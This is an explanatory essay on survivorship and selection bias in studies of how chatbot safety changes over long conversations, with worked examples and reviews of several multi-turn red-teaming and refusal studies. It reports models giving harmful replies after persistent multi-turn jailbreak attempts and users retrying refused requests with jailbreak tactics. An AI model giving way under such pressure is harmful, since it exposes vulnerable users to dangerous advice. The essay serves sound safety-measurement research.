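# Selection and Survivorship Bias in Measuring How Model Safety Changes with Conversation Length

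## What is measured when a study follows safety across a conversation

Developers train language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to decline harmful requests and to treat people in distress with care. Most tests of this training score a single reply to a single request. Others follow a whole conversation and report how safely the model behaves at the first exchange, the fifth or the fiftieth, and many of these find that safety falls along the way. Such a fall is easy to misread because the conversations that reach a fiftieth exchange are rarely a fair sample of those that began. Statisticians call it survivorship bias when a conclusion about all cases rests only on those that lasted long enough to be counted. This is a form of selection bias, which arises when the way cases enter a study depends on the thing being studied.

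OpenAI made the claim at issue in *Helping people when they need it most* (26 August 2025), writing that its safeguards work best in short exchanges and "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions", because "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as the exchange grows. For example, when someone mentions suicidal intent, ChatGPT may correctly point to a hotline at first but, after many messages over a long period, give an answer that breaks OpenAI's rules. The post gives no figures for how much less reliable the safeguards become, or after how many messages.

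That passage contains two claims. The first is that unsafe replies are more common late in long conversations, and the second is that length causes this by wearing down the model's training. Training sets a model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, and these don't change during a conversation, so the second claim cannot be literally true. "Degrade" has to mean that the same weights give worse replies when the text in front of the model is longer or different. A count of unsafe replies by position, in a fair sample of real conversations, would support the first claim. Supporting the second requires comparing replies to the same request when only the preceding text differs.

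OpenAI's later posts give numbers for long conversations, but these don't settle either claim. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) reported that the company's latest models were over 95% reliable in a set of long conversations picked for their higher likelihood of failure. It also reported that, on one such test, the newer model's safety held up better as conversations went on, and warned that error rates from its tests do not represent ordinary traffic. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, the company built its mental-health tests around cases in which existing models did not yet respond ideally. Selecting cases this way can make a new model look better than it is. Replies vary from run to run, so a set of an older model's failures will include some that happened by chance, and an equally good successor would do better on the set.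 *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) reported that safe responses in long conversations had improved by 50% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 16% in cases of harm to others. It gave no starting rates, and it compared versions of the system, whereas the 2025 claim was about short and long conversations.

### The basic terms

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Its context window is the largest number of tokens it can take in at once. Windows have grown from about 2,000 tokens in GPT-3 to 2 million in Grok 4 Fast, according to *When Refusals Fail* (Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues, 2025). The model bases each reply on as much of the conversation so far as the service puts into the window. A system prompt, which is a set of instructions from whoever operates the service, usually comes before the user's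 first message. It may assign a persona, a character or role for the model to maintain, such as a tutor or a companion. Otherwise, the model shows the default character its developer trained into it. Persona drift is movement away from the assigned persona or the default character during a conversation.

A turn is one user message and the model's reply, but not all papers count this way. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (Salmani and Lewis, 2026) numbers single messages from zero, so the reply at its "depth 101" belongs to turn 51. The history is everything in the conversation before the scored message. A probe is a fixed test question that researchers ask the model after a history they chose.

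The refusal rate is the share of scored requests that the model declines. A high rate is good when the requests are harmful but a fault when they are harmless. For some conversations it is the wrong measure, because a person in crisis, for example, needs a substantive answer. A jailbreak is an attempt, in one message or over several turns, to draw out an answer that the model should refuse. The attack success rate is the share of these attempts that work, and it means little unless the number of tries is also reported. Because these studies produce thousands of replies, most rely on an automated judge, a second language model that labels each reply safe or unsafe.

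### Five quantities that share a name

A paper that plots "safety at turn t" may be showing any of five quantities. Three are counts of failures in conversations as they unfold, and the other two are comparisons from experiments in which the researcher sets the conversation history. Below, "failure" means any reply that a given study counts as unsafe.

The simplest count is the rate among conversations that reach the turn:

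rate(t) = failures at turn t ÷ conversations that reach turn t

An operator who wants to know what share of the service's replies at turn 30 are unsafe needs the unsafe rate among conversations that reach that turn. The denominator at turn t is the number at risk, meaning the conversations still running, and it usually shrinks as t grows.

The hazard leaves out every conversation that has already failed:

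hazard(t) = first failures at turn t ÷ conversations that reach turn t with no earlier failure

A live monitor has to estimate how likely a model that has not yet failed is to fail at the current turn. *Time-To-Inconsistency* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2025) used this measure to follow nine models through up to eight messages that pressed them to abandon a correct answer. The failures in that study are wrong answers rather than harmful ones, but the calculation is the same.

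The cumulative failure rate goes back to everyone who started:

cumulative(t) = conversations with at least one failure by turn t ÷ all conversations started

A parent or a regulator would ask for this one, since it gives the chance that a person who opens a conversation meets at least one unsafe reply by turn t. It can never fall. *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability* (2026) plots its mirror image, the share of questions on which a model has kept its answer at every turn so far; one switch counts against all later turns, even if the model switches back. If every conversation runs its full length, the hazards give the same result:

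cumulative(t) = 1 − (1 − hazard(1)) × (1 − hazard(2)) × … × (1 − hazard(t))

When some conversations end early without a failure, the Kaplan–Meier estimator from medical statistics can estimate how many would have stayed safe if all had continued. It does this by multiplying together, turn by turn, the share of ongoing conversations that pass each turn without a failure. *SaFeR-Steer* (2026) applies this method to dialogues of up to ten turns. The estimate is sound only if the conversations that ended early would have been as likely to fail later as those that continued.

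For the effect of a history on a fixed probe, researchers put the same question to the model twice:

effect of history H = failure rate on the probe after H − failure rate on the probe with no history

The practical question is whether the earlier content changes how the model responds to the current request. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) tests this cleanly by giving an AI agent each test request once with its stored memory of earlier work and once without any. *TurnWise* (2026) makes a similar comparison for quality, between a model's reply at the end of a conversation and its reply to an equivalent single request.

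The last quantity is the effect of token count alone:

effect of n tokens = failure rate on the probe with n tokens of filler − failure rate with no filler

A company deciding whether to trim or restart long conversations needs to know how length alone affects safety. Hadeliya and colleagues gave four models harmful tasks to carry out with software tools and padded the tasks with up to 200,000 tokens. When the padding was random tokens, GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate on harmful tasks rose from about 5% to about 40%. Grok 4 Fast's fell from about 80% to about 10% according to the paper's abstract, or by half according to its results section. Length alone therefore changed the two models' refusal rates in opposite directions. Grok 4 Fast's score on harmless tasks also fell to zero at 200,000 tokens, so the drop in refusals did not make it better at doing harm.

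### One data set, three curves

The three counts can disagree even when no conversation ends early. Jamil and Schmitt (2026), in *TAF-MED*, wrote 500 three-turn scripts in which a user with serious symptoms declares a plan to self-treat, asks for guidance on medication, and then asks twice more in other ways. Eight models answered every script, which makes 4,000 conversations, and all of them ran to the third turn whatever the model had replied. An automated judge marked a reply unsafe if it materially advanced the plan. The published counts give these figures:

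| | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate among conversations that reach the turn | 26.4% | 63.0% | 53.1% |
| Hazard of a first failure | 26.4% (1,054 of 4,000) | 53.8% (1,585 of 2,946) | 16.5% (225 of 1,361) |
| Cumulative failure rate | 26.4% | 66.0% | 71.6% |

The cumulative rate worsens steadily, though a reader who saw only the hazard might conclude that the models had largely recovered by turn 3. The plain rate falls between turns 2 and 3 partly because 495 of the 2,521 conversations that were unsafe at turn 2 returned to a safe reply. That return does the user little good if the earlier advice was dangerous.

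Much of the drop in the hazard comes from a change in which conversations remain. Each model began with 500 conversations. Of the 1,361 that reached turn 3 without a failure, 334 came from Grok 4.3 and only 41 from Gemini 2.5 Pro. Grok's hazard at that turn was 3.6% and Gemini's was 65.9%, so the pooled figure gives much more weight to the model that fails less. If all eight models count equally, the turn-3 hazard is about 26% instead of 16.5%, while the turn-2 hazard hardly changes (about 56% against 53.8%). The mix of models alone therefore lowers the turn-3 hazard by about ten percentage points. The same selection probably happens within each model, since the scripts on which it gets through two turns without failing will tend to be those on which it was unlikely to fail from the start. Such lasting differences between conversations are called heterogeneity.

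None of the three rows isolates the effect of the history. To isolate it, Jamil and Schmitt would have had to ask the models the follow-up questions without the history as well, but each would then have been a different request. A question about what doctors usually prescribe is innocent until the person asking has announced a plan to self-treat. OpenAI similarly observed in its May 2026 post that a request that looks ordinary alone can mean something else after earlier signs of distress. A probe that measures change in the model must therefore have the same right answer with and without the history.

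"The effect of twenty turns" is also hard to isolate because the subject of a study helps shape the conversation. Fresh and Shin (2026), in *What Is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?*, analyze this problem in studies where political scientists have people talk to a chatbot and then survey their attitudes. They imagine a therapist and an internet troll, both randomly assigned to a rude chatbot. The therapist calms the exchange and the troll escalates it, so they have quite different conversations under the same assignment. Random assignment lets researchers estimate the effect of being sent to the rude chatbot, but they need further assumptions to estimate the effect of the rudeness each person actually met. Safety studies have the same problem, except that the subject is the model. Researchers can assign an opening message, a system prompt or the instructions for a simulated user, but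 the model under test writes half of the history. If it gives way at turn 3, that concession is part of what it reads at turn 4.

### Why a curve can fall

If a study shows a model refusing fewer harmful requests at later turns, at least six explanations are possible, and more than one may be true.

The conversations that reach later turns may differ from those that end early. In *CoMPASS* (Singh, Keavney and colleagues, 2026), a language model played a user who grows attached to a chatbot, for at most 12 turns. The simulated user could stop early if the chatbot resisted so firmly that pressing on would look implausible, or if it had accepted the attachment so fully that nothing remained to escalate. Most conversations ended before turn 12, so an average at that turn covers only those in which the chatbot had done neither. Real users who give up after a refusal similarly remove their conversations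 from the sample at later turns.

Survivorship bias can make a model look better as well as worse. Li and colleagues found that the hazard of a first wrong answer was lower the more a user's messages had shifted in total, and they suggested that models adapt in conversations that survive many shifts. Selection would produce the same pattern, because a conversation accumulates many shifts only if it lasts, and the conversations that last are those where the model was unlikely to abandon its correct answer. The analysis accounted for the model, subject and difficulty band, but questions within a band still differ, so adaptation remains a guess.

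Later requests may be harder than earlier ones. *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) scored 25 models on 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm, by the share of clinicians' criteria that the final reply met. The average was 74.2% for single-turn conversations and 68.5% for longer ones, nearly all of three turns. Rein and colleagues decline to call the gap decay because the longer tasks may be harder, their criteria may demand more, and the model answers after a context that it partly wrote. They also tried to track decline turn by turn but withdrew the measure because clinicians' labels for individual turns agreed barely more often than chance. In the TAF-MED scripts, among conversations with a safe first reply, the share that turned unsafe at turn 2 ranged from 21.5% for one kind of follow-up to 79.9% for another. A study that placed the kind with the higher rate late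 in its conversations would report a steep decline.

Earlier content may influence the model, since language models tend to continue in the manner of the preceding text. A history that contains partial concessions makes further concessions more likely. This is a real change in behaviour, but it depends on what the history contains, and a long, innocuous history might have no such effect. The number of tokens alone may instead weaken the safeguard, although the padding results above give no reason to expect an effect in the same direction in every model.

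The cumulative failure rate may rise over a conversation simply because the model has had more chances to fail. If a model fails on 5% of attempts, independently, and never changes, the chance of at least one failure in 20 attempts is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%, even though the hazard, the chance of failure at each attempt, stays at 5%. *MT-JailBench* (2026) points out a similar problem in comparisons between attack methods, where a higher success rate may reflect only a larger budget of attempts.

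Finally, the judge may err more on long transcripts. In a small pilot for *Enjoy Your Talk* (2026), an automated judge rated the models' empathy higher than human raters did, by 0.18 points in early turns and 0.50 points in late ones. This kind of growing leniency would hide a decline in safety, and a judge that became harsher over the conversation could show a decline that didn't happen.

In the long runs of Salmani and Lewis's study, a second copy of each model played the user and pursued one harmful goal for 51 turns. Conversations continued after the first unsafe reply, so neither early endings nor stopping at the first success can explain the result. Across three models and two harmful requests, with 2,500 conversations for each pairing, the share of safe replies fell from 85–100% at turn 1 to 15–44% at turn 51. This is strong evidence that a persistent user can make these models less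 safe on these two requests, but it does not identify the cause. Salmani and Lewis note that turn number, accumulated user messages and the model's own earlier replies all change together. A single automated judge also scored every reply.

Several of these explanations do not reduce the danger to users. An attacker who succeeds on the twentieth try has the harmful answer, even if the model was no weaker then than on the first. If people bring up their most serious problems late in a conversation, the safeguards have to work late, even if the same question would have gone badly at turn 1. Only influence from earlier content and weakening from token count are decay in any useful sense, and they need different fixes. Trimming the text may fix weakening from token count, while influence from earlier content may require training the model to weigh the whole conversation, or adding a check that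 does so.

Survival is a more awkward case because a high failure rate among conversations that reach turn 50 is real for the people in them, but limiting length might not help those people. They could open a new chat and make the same request to the same model. Only judge error harms nobody directly, though a lenient judge can conceal harm. For the hotline example in OpenAI's 2025 post, the informative experiment would give the model the late message twice, once after the full conversation and once after a short one that contains the same disclosure of suicidal intent.

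## Checking which conversations reach the later turns

After a refusal, a user may rephrase the request, change the subject or close the window. If they close the window, their conversation is missing from the counts for all later turns. Dropout is informative when conversations end for reasons related to the behaviour under study. The remaining conversations are then not a fair sample of those that started, however many there are. They would be a fair sample if users stopped for reasons unrelated to the model's replies, such as arriving at their train station.

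### How dropout links refusals to users

Epidemiologists analyze this problem with causal diagrams, in which an arrow runs from each cause to its effect. A diagram for a chatbot must include the user's intent, the model's refusal and the continuation of the conversation. An arrow runs from intent to refusal, because models refuse harmful requests more often than harmless ones. Another runs from intent to continuation, because determined users keep going after curious ones stop. A third runs from refusal to continuation, because a refusal gives people a reason to leave. Continuation is therefore a common effect of intent and refusal, and anyone who counts replies at turn 5 looks only at conversations that continued.

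Hernán, Hernández-Díaz and Robins (2004), in *A Structural Approach to Selection Bias*, traced many kinds of bias to this one structure. In one example, a gene variant and smoking both cause heart disease but are otherwise unrelated. Among heart patients, those without the variant are more likely to smoke than those with it, because something else probably caused their illness.

The same thing can happen in a chat log. Suppose 200 determined users and 200 casual users talk to a model that refuses half of each group. Determined users continue 90% of the time, whether the model answers or refuses. Casual users continue 80% of the time after an answer and 30% after a refusal. Determined users then make up 75% of those who continue after a refusal (90 of 120) but only 53% of those who continue after an answer (90 of 170). A researcher looking only at second turns would find that users push harder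 after a refusal, and might conclude that refusals make users more determined, even though no user had changed.

Random assignment at the start does not prevent this bias. Hernán and colleagues describe a trial of an HIV treatment that, unknown to the researchers, does nothing to prevent AIDS. Side effects and severe illness both make some patients drop out. The treated patients who remain tend to be less ill, so the treatment seems to protect them. A company that randomly assigns users to a strict or a lenient model has the same problem at turn 10. The two groups were alike at turn 1, but the models' replies have since affected which users stayed. More data doesn't help because only chance differences shrink as a sample grows, as Hernán and colleagues point out.

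### Why the conversations must also differ

Dropout after refusals changes the shape of a refusal curve only when conversations are heterogeneous, with some persistently more likely than others to meet a refusal. If a model refused every request with the same 60% probability, the conversations still running would have a 60% refusal rate at every turn, no matter how many users had left.

Vaupel and Yashin (1985), in *Heterogeneity's Ruses*, showed how such differences mislead people who study populations. In their simplest case, 80% of a population leaves at a constant rate of 0.06 per unit of time and 20% at a constant rate of 0.01. The overall rate is an average of the two:

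overall rate = (share of those remaining who are in group 1 × rate in group 1) + (share in group 2 × rate in group 2)

The group's overall rate of leaving starts at 0.05 and falls to about 0.014 after 75 units of time, even though each person's risk stays the same, because most of the people likeliest to leave have left. Vaupel and Yashin apply this to released prisoners, whose rate of reoffending declines with time since release. Individuals may be reforming, or those likely to reoffend may mostly have done so early, leaving people who were always unlikely to.

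Another of their examples is closer to a refusal curve, because a refusal does not itself end a conversation. In an imaginary species, fat animals die sooner than lean ones. Every animal may gain weight between the ages of three and four while the average weight of the survivors stays the same. Selection can therefore hide a real change as well as create a false one. A model that became stricter as conversations lengthened could show a flat refusal curve if the users it refused most kept leaving.

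Vaupel and Yashin also explain how a disadvantaged population can have a lower death rate in old age than an advantaged one, because more of its frail members died young. A similar reversal can happen when a study compares two models and drops each conversation after its first unsafe reply. The model that fails more at the start may look safer at turn 10, because by then only the requests it handles well are left.

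### A worked example with 1,000 conversations

Take 1,000 conversations in which every request is harmful. In half of them the model refuses 90% of the time, and in the other half it refuses 30% of the time, perhaps because the harm is less obvious. These rates never change. Users continue with probability 0.8 after an answer and 0.7 after a refusal, so the share of conversations that go on from one turn to the next is:

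- 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.71 where the model refuses 90% of requests
- 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.77 where it refuses 30%

The gap is small but compounds with each turn. At turn t, 500 × 0.71^(t−1) conversations remain in the first half and 500 × 0.77^(t−1) remain in the second.

| | Turn 1 | Turn 5 | Turn 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations left with a 90% refusal rate | 500 | 127 | 23 |
| Conversations left with a 30% refusal rate | 500 | 176 | 48 |
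| Number at risk | 1,000 | 303 | 71 |
| Observed refusal rate | 60% | 55% | 49.5% |
| Observed rate if only 0.5 continue after a refusal | 60% | 44% | 34% |
| Observed rate if 0.8 continue after a refusal and 0.7 after an answer | 60% | 65% | 70% |

A reader who saw only the observed refusal rate would probably conclude that the model's safeguards had weakened. If half of users leave after a refusal, the safeguards appear to weaken much more, though only 167 conversations reach turn 5 and 25 reach turn 10. If refusals instead make users more likely to stay, the same unchanging model appears to become stricter.

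The ratio between the two continuation probabilities determines how fast the mix changes. Their level affects only how many conversations are left. Halving the probabilities from 0.8 and 0.7 to 0.4 and 0.35 would leave the observed refusal rates exactly the same, but fewer than 20 conversations would reach turn 5.

This can happen even if refusals don't drive anyone away. Suppose that users ignore the model's reply, but those with more obviously harmful requests continue 71% of the time and the others 77%. The first four rows of the table would stay the same. The refusal curve from a log therefore cannot show by itself whether refusals make people leave or whether the people who are refused would have left anyway.

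One useful check is to calculate the refusal rate at turn 1 for only the conversations that reach the later turns. In the main version of the example, the 71 conversations that reach turn 10 had a refusal rate of about 47% at turn 1, compared with 60% for all 1,000, so they already differed at the start. Their rate at turn 10 is slightly higher than their rate at turn 1, so the apparent decline disappears. The rate is higher at turn 10 because these conversations can include an earlier refusal only if the user stayed after it, while a refusal at turn 10 counts even if the user then leaves.

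Differences as large as 30% versus 90% are plausible in a real log, especially one that pools several models. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) released *LMSYS-Chat-1M*, a set of one million conversations that people held with 25 models on a free website. They ran OpenAI's moderation filter, which scores text for harmful content, on every message. For every 100 conversations in which the filter flagged a user message, it flagged a reply in about 6 with Llama-2-13B-chat and about 95 with Vicuna-33B. Part of that gap may be because each model's users asked for different things.

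### Do refusals make users leave?

The example assumes that refusals make some users stop. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, tested this on logs of real conversations. Users who met a refusal had asked for different things than users who got an answer, so comparing the two groups directly would mislead. Kireyev therefore compared near-identical requests, where it is largely a matter of chance which users meet a refusal, as in a randomized experiment. Language models choose their words partly at random, so a model can refuse a request in one conversation and answer the same request in another. For example, one request for a story appears word for word in 10 conversations with a version of GPT-4-Turbo, which refused it nine times and complied once.

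The conversations came from LMSYS-Chat-1M and from *WildChat* (2024), a collection of chats by people who received free access to ChatGPT models in exchange for letting researchers record them. Kireyev studied 15 models in 19 combinations of model and dataset sample, called cells, with 354,127 conversations in all. The analysis covers English conversations whose first message got at least a slight score from OpenAI's moderation filter. That threshold is low enough to let in harmless requests, including a medical exam question about a facial nerve. An automated judge decided whether the first reply was a refusal, and the outcome was whether the user sent another message. The quantity of interest in each cell is:

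effect of a refusal = share of refused conversations that continued − share of them that would have continued after an answer

Nobody can observe the last term, so Kireyev estimated it from conversations in which the model did answer. Kireyev predicted from the text of a first message how likely the user was to continue, then corrected the prediction by giving more weight to answered conversations whose first messages resembled the refused ones. As a cross-check, Kireyev paired refused and answered conversations by the similarity of their first messages.

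Thirteen of the 19 cells had enough data for a precise estimate. In seven of these, refusals reduced the share of users who continued by about 3 to 17 percentage points. The last column below gives this drop as a share of the users who would otherwise have continued, calculated from figures in Kireyev's analysis of labelling errors.

| Model and sample | Effect in points (95% interval) | Share of continuing users lost |
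|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 version, WildChat risky requests | −17.4 (−28.3 to −6.5) | 51% |
| GPT-4-Turbo, November 2023, WildChat risky requests | −13.4 (−19.7 to −7.1) | 49% |
| Vicuna-33b, LMSYS | −11.9 (−16.0 to −7.7) | 40% |
| GPT-4-Turbo, January 2024, WildChat risky requests | −9.8 (−14.8 to −4.9) | 32% |
| GPT-4o, WildChat general traffic | −7.6 (−12.6 to −2.7) | 42% |
| Vicuna-13b, LMSYS | −7.1 (−12.7 to −1.4) | 24% |
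| GPT-4o, WildChat risky requests | −2.9 (−4.4 to −1.5) | 29% |

The other six cells show no distinguishable effect. For the original Llama-13b, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini in general traffic, any effect is probably small, since the estimates lie within about a point of zero and the intervals are narrow. A sizeable effect remains possible for Koala-13b and for GPT-4o-mini on risky requests, where the intervals run from slightly above zero to losses of 6.4 and 11.5 points.

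The sixth is GPT-3.5-turbo on risky requests, where refusals seemed to increase continuation by 8.2 points (interval −5.9 to +22.2). Kireyev traced the positive figure to persistent users. In that cell, 78% of the nonblank messages that followed a refusal repeated or escalated the refused request. When Kireyev compared only pairs of conversations from different users, the estimate shrank to 1.9 points and remained indistinguishable from zero.

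Retrying is common elsewhere too. Across the 13 cells, 58% of non-blank messages after a refusal tried the same request again and another 20% used jailbreak tactics, compared with 6.5% of messages after an answer that used such tactics. These figures cover only users who continued, so, as with the determined and casual users above, they cannot separate the effect of refusals prompting people to push harder from the effect of other users leaving. Either way, later turns after a refusal contain a different mix of requests from first turns.

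### What the example takes from RAW

The 10-point drop in the worked example, from 0.8 to 0.7, lies within the range that Kireyev measured, but it is mild in relative terms because it removes only one in eight of the users who would have continued. The seven cells lost between a quarter and a half of such users, which is closer to the version of the example in which half of users leave after a refusal. If every refusal had the relative effect found in those seven cells, the example's observed refusal rate would fall from 60% to between 38% and 50% by turn 5.

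That calculation extends the result well beyond what Kireyev measured. RAW covers only the first reply and the user's next message. Kireyev counts single messages, so the paper's "turn 3" is the user's second message. By later turns, conversations have diverged too much for the method to find near-identical ones. The example also assumes that each conversation's refusal rate stays constant, that there are only two kinds of conversation, and that users neither tire nor change their requests. The finding about retries suggests that the last assumption is often false.

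The size of the effect also depends heavily on the users. The same version of GPT-4o lost 7.6 points in WildChat's general traffic and 2.9 in a sample of only risky requests. Kireyev warns against applying the figures to consumer products because both datasets attract enthusiasts and testers. Some of the smaller effects depend on the judge. When Kireyev relabelled the replies with a different automated judge, the loss for Vicuna-13b dropped from 7.1 points to 1.8 and was no longer distinguishable from zero, though the results for the three GPT-4 and GPT-4-Turbo versions held up.

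The dropout effect is hardest to measure in some of the strict models, whose refusals could make it largest. Llama-2-13b-chat, for example, refused 68% of the risky first messages. That left too few answered ones for comparison, and its estimate was too imprecise to count among the 13.

People who leave a conversation may also start a new one. In the largest cell, 93% of conversations came from internet addresses with more than one conversation, and some users sent the same request again in a new chat. When a user resends a refused request this way, it appears in the log again as turn 1 of a new conversation. If users do this often, the refusal rate at turn 1 rises, and the later decline looks even steeper.

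With Koala-13b, users who met a refusal were 21 percentage points less likely to continue than users who got an answer. After Kireyev adjusted for what users had asked, the gap was 3 points. Most of the original gap arose because users with risky requests tended to leave early whatever the model did. The 3-point estimate is the relevant figure for an operator who wants to know how fewer refusals would affect business. For anyone reading a refusal curve from a log, the full gap may matter more, because it affects which conversations remain at the next turn.

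### How long real conversations are

Most conversations in public logs are too short to say much about late turns.

| Log | Source of the conversations | Mean turns | Median turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | Visitors to a free site for trying out models | 2.0 | 1 |
| WildChat | Users of a free ChatGPT service | 2.5 | 1 |
| ShareChat | Chats that users of five platforms shared publicly | 4.6 | 2 |

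The medians and the ShareChat figures come from *ShareChat* (2025), which collected 142,808 conversations. People decide to share a chat after seeing how it went, so the longer conversations in this dataset may not be typical of the platforms. Lengths also vary widely between products. In a subset of the same data, *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) found a median of three exchanges for ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok but one for Perplexity. The mean for Gemini was 11.2, so most of its late turns must come from a small number of very long conversations.

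In *WildChat*, 41% of conversations have more than one turn and 3.7% go beyond ten. Users who reached a second turn therefore continued with an average probability of about 0.77 at each later turn, compared with 0.41 after the first. Some users may become more engaged as they go, but the rise would also appear if each user's chance of continuing stayed fixed, because those with a single quick question would leave after the first turn. The probabilities of 0.7 and 0.8 in the worked example therefore suit WildChat's later turns but are too high for its first.

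If a curve for WildChat runs to turn 11, its last point is based on fewer than one conversation in 25, and these probably come from unusual users. Heavy users seem to have longer conversations. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) studied people with at least 100 conversations over at least 90 days and found nearly twice as many turns per conversation as in WildChat, where almost 95% of users had only one conversation. WildChat's users also knew that others would see what they wrote, which may have discouraged some from raising the sensitive matters that can come up in long private conversations.

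The public conversations are even shorter relative to laboratory test texts when measured in tokens. *ThoughtTrace* (2026) reports that nearly 60% of WildChat conversations and over 90% of LMSYS-Chat-1M conversations contain fewer than 1,000 tokens. These logs contain almost no evidence about the lengths tested in experiments that pad a request with up to 200,000 tokens.

### Other reasons conversations run long or stop

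A difficult task can make a conversation longer. In a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, people answered multiple-choice questions with help from a language model. In *Confirmation bias* (2025), Recchia, Mangat and colleagues reanalyzed the data by the number of messages people sent. In a replication of the experiment, people answering questions of factual knowledge sent an average of 3.6 messages when their final answer was correct and 5.8 when it was wrong. In the original data, the averages were 4.5 and 5.6.

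Accuracy fell steeply with conversation length. Recchia and colleagues suggest that participants answered by themselves when they knew the answer and turned to the model when they didn't. Long conversations would then mark the questions that people found hard, so the decline need not mean that the model got worse. On a reading-comprehension test from the same experiment, length and accuracy had no significant relationship, so the link depends on the task.

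Dissatisfaction might have a similar effect, though the evidence is harder to interpret. *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (2024) found that LMSYS conversations in which users comment on the model's replies last 5.5 turns on average, against 2 for the whole dataset. Part of that gap arises because users can only comment from the second turn onward and have more opportunities to do so in longer conversations. A fairer comparison would leave out single-turn conversations.

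Researchers write the stopping rules for simulated users. In *One Battle After Another* (2025), a test of how well models follow instructions over up to 50 turns, a dialogue ends when the simulated user's patience runs out. Half of the best models' dialogues had ended by around turn 15, and half of the other models' by around turn 10. The paper's survival curves count every dialogue that started, so these early endings don't bias them. An average score for only the dialogues still running at turn 15 would make a model look much better than it is, because the failed dialogues have already ended. The paper attributes steep drops at turns 4–5 and 11–12 to a limit on the complexity that models can handle. However, the first drop comes just when patience can first run out, so the stopping rule may explain some of its timing.

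A cap on the number of turns is less harmful if it applies equally to every conversation. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) compared real conversations with a customer-service agent to simulated ones capped at eight turns, and 25.2% of the simulated conversations reached the cap. The cap doesn't distort the counts at turns 1 to 8, but it leaves no data beyond turn 8. The more serious problem is that the simulated users stayed much longer than real customers, with a median of six turns compared with three. A late turn in the simulation therefore represents a kind of conversation that is much rarer in practice.

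A token limit affects some conversations earlier than others. *Mitigating the Carbon Footprint of Chatbots as Consumers* (2025) describes a chatbot whose model accepted up to 8,192 tokens, and some users filled that space with their first message, possibly to have a document summarized or code checked. If a service ends conversations at its limit, those with long documents end first, and the late turns come mostly from people who write short messages. If it drops the oldest text instead, the conversation continues, but the model no longer receives all of it.

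Moderation can remove the failures a study is trying to count. *DyMT-ESB* (2026) tested models for social bias in multi-turn dialogues and ran a moderation filter over the finished transcripts. The filter would have blocked a growing share of dialogues at later turns, though some of those it let through still contained biased replies. In a live service, such a filter would leave the cleaner conversations in the sample and make the model look safer as conversations get longer. *DyMT-ESB* also found that models often switched between biased and unbiased replies within a dialogue. The more replies vary in this way, the less each one helps predict the next, and the less removing failed conversations changes the average of the rest.

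Releasing a dataset can add another filter. The public version of WildChat leaves out content that a moderation filter flagged, so Kireyev had to use a restricted version that retains it. If one flagged message is enough to exclude a conversation, longer conversations are more likely to be excluded. With a 2% chance of a flag at each turn, the release would lose 2% of one-turn conversations but 18% of ten-turn ones. LMSYS-Chat-1M avoids this problem because Zheng and colleagues kept unsafe conversations in it. However, they count a conversation as unsafe if the filter flags any message in it, so their unsafe rate is cumulative and rises with length.

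A researcher who knows why conversations ended can often predict the direction of the bias, and may be able to correct for it by giving more weight to the kinds of conversation that tend to end early. In the table below, "down" means that the observed refusal rate for harmful requests is lower than it would have been if every conversation had continued, so the model looks less safe than it is. "Up" means the reverse. Each row assumes that the model is more likely to refuse in some conversations than in others and that the model itself does not change.

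| Why conversations end | What is missing from later turns | Direction of the bend |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons unrelated to the request or the reply | A random share | None, but estimates become less certain |
| Users leave after a refusal | Requests the model usually refuses | Down |
| Users with obviously harmful requests leave early, whatever the reply | Requests the model usually refuses | Down |
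| Users leave after an answer and stay to retry after a refusal | Requests the model usually answers | Up |
| Users leave once they have solved their problem | Easy questions | Accuracy seems to fall; refusals rise if users with refused requests stay |
| A simulated user loses patience with the model's mistakes | Tasks the model does badly | Performance seems to improve |
| A simulated user stops after either firm resistance or full acceptance | Both extremes | Up or down, depending on which extreme is more common |
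| An attacker stops after succeeding | Requests on which the model gave way | Up |
| Moderation ends or deletes conversations with unsafe replies | Requests on which the model gave way | Up |
| The same cap on turns applies to everyone | Everything after the cap | None before the cap |
| The context window fills up | Conversations with long messages or documents | Up or down, depending on how often the model refuses such requests |

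## Holding the set of conversations fixed

Most of the biases in the table above arise because the set of conversations changes from one turn to the next. A researcher who runs an experiment, instead of reading a log, can prevent that by scoring the same conversations at every length. Survey researchers call such a set a panel. A panel of the 1,000 conversations in the worked example would show the model's true refusal rate of 60% at turns 1, 5 and 10.

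### The procedure

1. Choose the histories before seeing any results. Each must be at least as long as the longest length under study.
2. Cut every history at the same set of lengths, including zero, which leaves the model with no history at all.
3. Attach the same probes to every cut, each in its own branch. A branch is a separate copy of the conversation that ends with the reply to one probe.
4. Run every conversation to its full length, whatever the model replies. Neither a refusal nor an unsafe reply ends it.
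5. Count the runs that return nothing usable, and report the number at each length.

Running each probe in a separate branch of the conversation keeps it from affecting later measurements. If a researcher put the probes into the conversation itself, a model that answered a harmful probe at turn 10 would still have that answer in its context at turn 20.

The result is an average of differences:

change from length j to length k = average, over all histories and probes, of (score at k − score at j)

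The score is 1 if the model refuses the probe and 0 if it doesn't. Each combination of history and probe appears on both sides of the subtraction, so if one probe always draws more refusals than the others, that difference cancels out.

Missing runs bring selection back on a small scale, because they rarely go missing at random. A provider's filter may block replies to harmful requests, and long histories are more likely to exceed a limit. A researcher can calculate how much this could matter by assuming the best and the worst about the missing replies:

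lowest possible failure rate = failures ÷ all runs started

highest possible failure rate = (failures + missing runs) ÷ all runs started

If 4% of runs are missing at some length, the two rates are four percentage points apart. This gap hardly affects a fall of 50 points but could account for a fall of three.

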